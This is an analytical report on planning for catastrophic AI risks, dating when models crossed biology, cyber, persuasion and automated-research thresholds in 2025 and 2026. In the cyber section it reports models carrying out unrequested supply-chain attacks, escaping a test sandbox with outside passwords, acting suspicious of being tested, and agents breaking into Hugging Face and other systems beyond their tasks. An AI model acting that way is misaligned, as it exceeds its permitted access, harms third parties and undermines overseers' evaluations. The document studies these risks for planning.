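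Jackson and colleagues recommend a different kind of averaging, in which analysts combine the results of several risk models, as weather forecasters do. Those models estimate the same quantity, and the planner chooses what to do only after combining the estimates. Averaging plans combines the actions instead, and some actions are useless when only half done. For example, half the money for a vaccine factory may produce no vaccine.

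### Measures that lower one risk and raise another

A measure that planners fund can reduce some dangers and increase others. Restricting the best models to vetted users keeps them from criminals and terrorists, but it also gives a few organisations abilities that nobody else has. The release factors that Anterola and colleagues use would reflect the fall in misuse but not the change in who holds power. The table gives the most likely direction of each effect.

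| Measure | Biology | Cyber offence | AI takeover | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the best models to vetted users | lower | lower | little change | higher |
| Publish model weights | higher | higher | unclear | lower |
| Merge the leading AI projects into one | lower | lower | lower if it ends a race | higher |
| Screen DNA orders | lower | none | slightly lower | none |
| Have outsiders audit AI developers | slightly lower | slightly lower | lower | lower |

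The survival formula can combine these effects. Suppose restricted access lowers the biology risk from 2 to 1 percent and the cyber offence risk from 3 to 2 percent, but raises the power concentration risk from 5 to 7 percent. The chance of survival then falls slightly, from 81.3 percent to 81.2 percent (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.93). Someone planning for a "misuse stage" would count only the two improvements and recommend the measure.

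The measure breaks even if it raises the risk from power concentration by about 1.9 points. If outside audits held the increase to one point, the chance of survival would be 82.1 percent, so restricted access could be worth having only with audits. The estimated cut in cyber risk also depends on who counts as a vetted user. If hospitals and small software firms lose access along with criminals, they can't use the model to find their own security flaws, and cyber risk may fall by less than a point or not at all.

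### When the numbers are very uncertain

The four critics of Ord doubt that even experts can estimate the probability of unprecedented events, and they disagree about whether rough numbers are better than none. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord asking readers to trust his estimates only to the right order of magnitude, which leaves room for an error of about threefold in either direction.

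Errors of that size affect some conclusions much more than others. If the risk of takeover is really 30 percent and the risk from biology is 0.7 percent, removing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth 42 percent more than removing a point of biological risk. If the risks are 3.3 percent and 6 percent, it is worth 3 percent less. A planner who knows that one project removes twice as many points as another for the same money can therefore safely choose it in either case. Ord's proportional shares are much more sensitive to these errors, because over the same ranges takeover's share could be anything from about half of biology's to 45 times as large.

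The ranking of two measures may be clear even when their estimated benefits overlap, because both estimates may depend on the same unknown. Suppose that overseeing automated research would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival if AI progress is slow and 4 points if it is fast. Repairing vulnerable software would add 0.3 or 1.5 points for the same price, so oversight is better in both cases. Screening DNA orders would add 0.6 or 1 point, so it is better than oversight only if progress is slow. Even then, oversight has the higher expected value unless the chance of fast progress is below about 3 percent. It is therefore useful to check whether the ranking changes between scenarios, and how likely the scenarios are in which it does.

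Anterola and colleagues give a real example of conclusions that differ in this respect. They compare the yearly harm that an AI model would add with a reference level of $1 billion. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than that whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year. Access for vetted users would add less on their central estimates, but this depends on how well the vetting works, which they had to guess. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. The reference level is also only a rough guide, because it comes from a Californian law about single incidents, while most of the harm they estimate comes from many small crimes.

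Ranking risks is a less demanding use of harm estimates than setting limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show the same measure doing the most good, which they find encouraging. Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires an upper bound, but most risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals are closer to lower bounds.

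Incomplete models can also get the ranking wrong if they leave out more for some dangers than for others. Analysts have listed many more ways for cyber attacks to unfold than for takeovers, so comparing total estimated harm will tend to favour work on cyber offence. When several models share an omission, they will agree because of it, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right. A planner can reduce this bias by entering an explicit guess, with a wide range, for each danger that nobody has modelled. Leaving power concentration blank would give it a weight of zero, which is almost certainly a worse estimate than a rough guess.

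If no ranking of the risks can be defended, a planner can look for measures that help against many of them. Ord's critics suggest first raising resilience to an acceptable level, for example by protecting supplies of food, water and medicine, and then spending on particular risks. This would help after an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid, but it would do little to remove a government that had used AI to make its rule permanent.

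## When each threshold was reached in 2025 and 2026

If AI systems had crossed all four danger thresholds within a few weeks, a planner could treat the crossings as a single event. Three kinds of evidence help show when each crossing happened. A company may designate a model, which means the company declares that the model has reached a threshold or says it can't rule this out. Researchers may measure what AI systems can do, or what people can do with them. AI may also play a part in a real incident.

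| Domain | Company designations | Measured results | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | May 2025: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (precaution). 17 July 2025: OpenAI's High (precaution) | June to August 2025: no significant gain for novices in completing laboratory work | September 2026: Anthropic says it blocked scientists whose use could support weapons development |
| Cyber offence | 5 February 2026: OpenAI's High (precaution). 1 September 2026: OpenAI's Critical | September 2026: UK government tests of Astra. November 2026: Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 | July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
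| Persuasion | none from OpenAI or Anthropic, which set no threshold | about November 2025 to April 2026: AI persuades people better than elite debaters do | reported use in political campaigns and covert influence operations |
| Automated research | none from Anthropic as of November 2026 | September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic report on themselves. November 2026: an outside estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | none comparable |

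The order in which the thresholds were reached depends on the kind of evidence. Companies designated biology first and cyber offence second. In measured results, persuasion has the clearest early crossing and biology has none. In real incidents, cyber offence is well ahead.

### Biology: early precautions and weak measurements

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and on 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their model could help a novice make a weapon, though neither had shown that it could. This caution is sensible when a mistake could kill many people, but it means each date marks when a company stopped being confident that its model was below the threshold. The model may have crossed the threshold earlier, later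 or not at all.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that began three weeks before OpenAI's decision. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, without the filters that normally block risky answers.

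The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

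The trial was too small to settle its main question. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share who finish from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The result makes a very large effect on single tasks unlikely, but it can't show whether the precautions of 2025 were necessary.

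Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that hands-on skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and better-trained users might achieve more.

Later models score well on written tests, but those scores are hard to interpret because the models refuse some questions. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a version of Astra for approved biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), this version has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, the laboratory version answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly and Astra answered 63.3 percent. Astra refused 29.2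 percent and the laboratory version 9.4 percent, so refusals probably explain much of the gap. To estimate ability that safety training may hide, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The laboratory version's adjusted score was 85 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. It passed the High mark on three of four tests with this adjustment, and OpenAI kept it at High, one level below Critical.

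Similarly, in September 2026 Anthropic treated its best models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, didn't change that. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which specialists used the model on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

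thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have put it above. Without such a number, outsiders can date only the company's change of mind.

There have been few real cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about poisons. He adds that there has been no major biological or chemical incident, and that little open research shows what the models could do at their best. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence either way, since few people attempt such attacks and the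 companies' safeguards may have stopped some of them.

### Cyber offence: two levels in seven months

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber offence, again as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It then ran further tests, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

A second model at this level followed within two months. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had released Terra at a tenth of Astra's price per token (a token is a chunk of text a few letters long). Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. Models with published weights are harder to protect, and Casper says they trail the best closed models by about six months. He expects that by around Christmas, one will match the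 cyber skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models of mid-2026.

The danger from ordinary criminals depends more on when an AI system that is cheap and easy to use without safeguards reaches a threshold than on when the best system does, which may be half a year earlier.

Tests support the claim that these models are strong at hacking. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that researchers had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). New flaws are a better test because a model might have read about some published ones during training. A Mozilla engineer who used Mythos 5.2 on the Firefox browser said it roughly doubled the previous version's discovery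 results, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result reflects both ability and behaviour, since an equally skilled model that stayed within its instructions would have scored zero.

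Models can also become more capable while misbehaving less. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, even though the models became better at finding flaws. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use than it did here.

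In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as two separate signs of growing risk. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year.

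Cyber offence is the only domain in which designations, tests and incidents all suggest that models had crossed the threshold by the autumn of 2026. Casper calls models at the level of Mythos 5 "very superhumanly good" at persistent attacks and at finding flaws. The incidents show that the ability exists, but not how much criminals have gained from it, because most involved AI systems that went beyond their tasks rather than people misusing them.

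### Persuasion: a measured lead without a threshold

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a designation for persuasion, but the experiments on it are larger and more conclusive than those in biology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points more than the control chat did.

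| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

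The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

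In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. This result matters because people whose survey answers change don't always act differently.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later, in September 2026, AI's effect on opinion among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to charity.

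Those follow-ups also help to date the crossing, because they took place five to ten months after the original conversations, with a median of ten. At least half of the conversations therefore probably happened around November 2025, before OpenAI first rated a model High in cyber offence and about seven months before the first version of the paper appeared in June 2026. Some of the models were older still, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had been available since August 2025.

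AI has crossed the danger threshold for persuasion if that threshold is outperforming the best human persuaders in text, but nobody has shown that it can change the result of a national election. The participants were paid to spend a median of 14 minutes in a conversation, which a political campaign can't easily arrange for millions of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues think how many people an AI reaches, and how often, may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

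### Automated research: self-reports and a disputed crossing

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February.

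Both claims are self-reports. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The companies know that investors will read such figures as signs of success and regulators may read them as signs of danger, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Neither claim is a designation under a safety framework. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the work gets done, since AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if people do the slow ones.

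One test for Anthropic's automated research threshold is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It put the company's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so the estimate can't show whether the pace has doubled.

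Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Days after METR's report, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, a decision to which thezvi objects strongly. They may disagree partly about which model to judge, since METR's figure reflects an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

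In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the company's position on automated research. METR objected to the small sample and broad questions in a staff survey, and said Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation. In November, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stands against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

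Anthropic then acted without a new designation. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Such a pause limits misuse by customers but doesn't by itself limit automated research, which uses models inside the company.

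### How far apart the crossings were

OpenAI has designated models in both biology and cyber offence, using the same two level names, so its dates allow the cleanest comparison.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology, 17 July 2025 | High in cyber offence, 5 February 2026 | 203 |
| High in cyber offence, 5 February 2026 | Critical in cyber offence, 1 September 2026 | 208 |
| High in biology, 17 July 2025 | still High in biology, 30 October 2026 | 470 so far |

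The time between the two domains reaching the same level was almost as long as the time between one domain reaching two different levels. In a stage model that treats High and Critical as successive stages, being wrong about the domain was therefore about as serious as being wrong by a whole stage.

Biology was the first domain to reach High, but cyber offence was the first to reach Critical. In the 470 days to 30 October 2026, the domains were at the same level for only 208 days, between February and September. For the other 262 days (56 percent), a single label for OpenAI's most dangerous model would have been wrong about one domain.

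Anthropic's designations give a longer gap. If Cotra is right that the company has crossed its threshold for automated research, it did so up to a year and a half after the biology precautions of May 2025. If Anthropic is right that it has not, the gap is longer and still growing. A funder that needs a year to redirect its grants could have prepared for biology and cyber offence together, since they were only seven months apart. If it had waited for the cyber designation before starting on automated research, it would have had over half a year until METR's report, but not the full year it needs.

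### How much the placement of the lines explains

These gaps would be misleading if they came mostly from how the companies define and apply their thresholds. One source of error is that OpenAI's standard of proof changed. It designated High in both domains as a precaution, but called Astra Critical only after more tests. If it had used the precautionary standard again on 7 August, when it couldn't rule out Critical, the step from High would have taken 183 days instead of 208.

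The dates can also be late because companies usually designate a model around its release, even if the capability appeared between releases. The delay can be longer for internal models, which the public may learn about months after they exist. Anthropic and OpenAI took their biology precautions about two months apart, so the difference between companies looks smaller than the 203 days between domains, though one pair of dates is weak evidence.

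The placement of the line matters much more. If capability in a domain rises by *r* units a day, raising the threshold by Δ units delays the crossing by Δ/*r* days. OpenAI's models took 208 days to get from High to Critical in cyber offence, so those levels are 208*r* apart. If progress before February was equally fast, setting the High line for cyber offence lower by 203*r*, or 98 percent of that distance, would have made cyber offence cross on the same day as biology.

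OpenAI had no method for setting its thresholds at equal levels of harm, so an error of that size is possible. Even the reversed order doesn't prove that the capabilities are uneven. A system that improved at everything at the same rate would reach the thresholds in the same order if they were, from lowest to highest, High in biology, High in cyber offence, Critical in cyber offence and Critical in biology.

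Some thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model below the new threshold might have been above the old one, or the reverse, so crossing dates can be compared over time only if each is recorded with the version of the threshold that applied.

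A company's staff can still use the dates as triggers for safeguards. But a government that concludes from them that AI became dangerous in biology seven months before it did in cyber offence is assuming that OpenAI's two High thresholds mark equally serious dangers.

### A measurement that would settle it

To test that assumption, researchers would need to apply the same threshold of harm to several domains. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber, biological and chemical attacks together and makes nine testable predictions about the first major one. Casper says an event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Researchers could compare the domains by the date of the first such event in each, but only after those events had happened.

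A better approach would estimate the yearly chance of such an event with each generation of models. Researchers would give the same series of old and new models, with safeguards off, to people who resemble likely attackers. They would measure success on safe substitutes for the real tasks, then combine the results with estimates of how many people would try and how well defences would work. The figures in this table are invented.

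| Models | Yearly chance of a major biological event | Yearly chance of a major cyber event |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Early 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Late 2026 | 1.1% | 4.0% |

Biology crosses a limit of 0.3 percent first, in mid-2025, but cyber offence is first to cross a limit of 1 percent, in early 2026. If real data looked like this, the order would depend on how much risk a society accepts, and neither domain would simply be ahead. If one domain came first at every reasonable limit, and by a similar margin, planners could treat the stagger as real.

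Persuasion would need a separate decision about what counts as harm, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and destroy no property. Automated research would need one too, since most of its danger comes through other capabilities.

The biology trials would be the most expensive part. Testing three generations of models against one shared internet group, with 320 people in each group, would require 1,280 participants. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, as many as Hong and colleagues scheduled, the trials would take about 200,000 hours of laboratory work. A cheaper trial could record how many steps each person completes instead of who finishes. With only 153 people, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group had got further at 21 of 22 steps, a difference that did not show up in the count of finishers.

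## Whether the gaps between capabilities will close

OpenAI's High designations in biology and cyber offence came 203 days apart. Such a gap would matter less if planners could predict later gaps, or if those gaps were shorter. Defenders of stage models have reason to hope for both. An AI model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, so one overall level might predict when each danger arrives. And once AI systems can do AI research, they might quickly improve the capabilities that still lag.

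### One factor or several

Suppose a hundred pupils sit tests in maths, history and French, and those who do well in one mostly do well in the others. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce this pattern. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow a factor. If one factor accounts for 80 percent of the variance (the differences between pupils' scores), one number per pupil summarises most of the information in the three test scores. To study AI, researchers analyse the scores of models instead of pupils.

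In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 1 would mean that scores on one predict scores on the other perfectly and 0 that they don't help at all. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The factors were only moderately correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

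In that study, models that companies had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The training may therefore have improved one ability while weakening the other. But 29 models is a small sample, and Burnell and colleagues describe the fit of their main analysis as somewhat poor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a later study with a larger sample, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks of AI ability. It found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. This seems to support the level assumption. The paper also treats this as a weakness of the tests, since many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

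### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns this common factor into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73 percent and one 10 points below gets 27 percent. Because the models and tests overlap, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

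Epoch's scale is arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

OpenAI's two High designations came about nine points apart on Epoch AI's index of general capability, although the uncertainty on each score is several points. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, the best model on the index was o3-pro, at 147.5. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber offence, scored 156.2. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person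 would need. At that rate, nine points would mean tasks more than three times as long.

A single number fits benchmark scores well but doesn't capture all the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a method closely related to factor analysis and finds one large component that accounts for about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at operating computers and finishing long tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced maths. The five models at the first extreme were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The models at the other extreme were all from OpenAI and included GPT-5.

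Claude's relative strength in software engineering and weakness in maths, or "Claudiness", probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the software advantage persists across most generations, while the maths gap may be narrowing. In maths, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general level. A company can apparently keep one ability ahead for years and let a weak one catch up.

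Epoch gives two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford the work. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, an ability that customers don't want, such as growing a dangerous virus, doesn't get that investment and need not improve with the rest. Epoch treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

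### Why a strong common factor can mislead

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models and observational scaling laws both mistake a model's size for a capability. Similarly, a factor analysis of shoe sizes and reading scores across a whole primary school would find a strong common factor, but it would mostly be age, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Observational scaling laws are a 2024 method that Ruan and colleagues used to predict performance from the benchmark scores of many existing models. The paper's own statistical model treats size separately, and it predicted scores on unseen tests better than observational scaling laws did.

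Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, falling only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. It warns that correlations are higher when the data span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose general capability rises by 15 points a year, close to Epoch's trend. Suppose also that each new model's capability in each of four domains differs from its general level by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points.

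| Models compared | Correlation between two domains | Variance on the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Released over three years | 0.87 | 90% |
| Released within six months | 0.16 | 37% |

The models are equally uneven in both rows. In a typical model, two domains differ by about seven points, or nearly six months of progress. The general rise of 45 points over three years is much larger than that difference, so a researcher could find that one factor accounts for 90 percent of the variance even though the dangers arrive months apart.

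A constant lag between two capabilities doesn't reduce their correlation. If every model scored exactly 10 points lower in biology than in cyber offence, the two scores would correlate perfectly. But if both thresholds were set at the same score and models improved by 15 points a year, they would still cross the biology threshold eight months after the cyber offence one.

Stage models can accommodate a constant lag because it is predictable, so planners can build it into the order of the stages. The random part of the gap is the problem. If it follows a bell curve with the spread used in the example, a 10-point lag would leave biology behind cyber offence in about 92 percent of AI models, but a 3-point lag would do so in only 66 percent. Planners could then rely on the order of domains that are far apart, but would need to prepare for either order when domains are close.

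The existing indices can't measure the real lags for the four dangers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate scales for maths, software and cyber offence, but Epoch sets each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show a sudden jump in one domain, or a model family that is unusually good at it, but not whether AI as a whole is advancing faster in cyber offence than in maths. The general index also includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 for the cyber version.

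Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. The common factor may therefore describe progress on those tasks better than progress in laboratory biology or in winning an official's trust. This is an inference, because nobody has measured all four dangers on one scale.

### Whether models are getting smoother

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. They call the change between generations the jaggedness trend, and a negative value means a model's abilities are becoming more even relative to people's. They suggest that training on a large, varied body of text may make a model's abilities more even, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make them less so.

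Much of that fall could come from the tests' maximum scores. The maths competition has 15 questions, and with the human figures that Morris and colleagues use, a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99, so its successor could gain at most 0.51 in maths, however much it improved. A perfect score on the visual puzzles is 1.57 standard deviations above average. As models approach full marks on both tests, the index must approach (2.50 − 1.57) / 2, or about 0.47, whether or not their underlying abilities converge.

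The formula can also make the index fall while the gaps between skills grow. Morris and colleagues cap each score, for example at three standard deviations either side of the human average, so that one extreme ability doesn't swamp the rest. They admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose one skill rises from 2 to 4 standard deviations above the human average and another from 5 to 9. The gap between them grows from 3 to 5, but with a cap of three, the index falls from 0.5 to zero because both skills end above the cap.

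An index with a maximum score is useful for finding where AI still falls short of people. It is much less useful for planning against cyberattacks, because a system far beyond human ability at hacking is more dangerous than one slightly beyond it. Morris and colleagues expect AI capabilities to remain uneven, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might train away its own weaknesses.

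### How automated research could close a gap

In a deep world, automated researchers would improve the one underlying ability, and performance would rise in every domain. In a contingent world, they would have to collect examples, build practice tasks and train a model for each domain separately. People do that work now, and it is expensive. Epoch AI argues that in this world developers must pay for every percentage point gained on every benchmark. Automated researchers could make the work much cheaper, so the gaps could still close quickly in a contingent world.

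AI systems might not need to be good at every part of AI research to speed it up. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that writing and debugging code is a major bottleneck in the field. A system that excels at coding could speed up research while people still choose which ideas to test.

Some of the work can't go much faster, because an automated researcher would also face the obstacles that Toner describes. For example, it would still have to wait for cells to grow, or wait months to learn whether a change of opinion had lasted.

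Let L be the time by which a domain would lag without any acceleration, f the part of that time that can't be shortened, and s the speed-up on the rest. The new lag is

f + (L − f) / s.

Suppose biology would reach its threshold 24 months after AI systems begin to speed up research. The table compares a case in which all 24 months are research that AI can accelerate with one in which six of those months are physical work.

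| Speed-up | All 24 months can go faster | Six months can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 18 months |
| 1.9 times | 12.6 months | 15.5 months |
| 2.8 times | 8.6 months | 12.4 months |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 7.8 months |

A funder that needs a year to redirect its grants could treat the research and biology transitions as one event if the speed-up were tenfold, even with the physical work included, but not if it were 1.9 times. The lag in the last column never falls below six months, however large the speed-up becomes.

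Testing also takes time. The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. At 15 index points a year, the best models gain 2.3 points in that time. At ten times that speed, they would gain 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The tested models would be long out of date by the time the results came out, so governments might not learn that AI had crossed the biology threshold until well after it happened.

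Faster progress also shortens the time between two domains reaching the same threshold, even if the difference in their scores stays the same. A domain that stays 10 points behind reaches the threshold eight months later if scores rise 15 points a year, and a little over four months later at 1.9 times that pace. The shorter delay is as good as convergence for a planner concerned with the delay itself, but a planner worried about systems that are brilliant at hacking and poor at judgement still faces that imbalance and has less time to respond.

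### How fast research is accelerating

In the table, 1.9 is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and 1.5 and 2.8 are the ends of its confidence interval, all measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. After an 11-week investigation, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. People still direct the research and mainly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

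These results weaken the case for a common stage model, in which progress speeds up only after AI can do research alone. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but the pace of progress has already roughly doubled. The acceleration can therefore shorten the gaps between capabilities before AI can do research alone.

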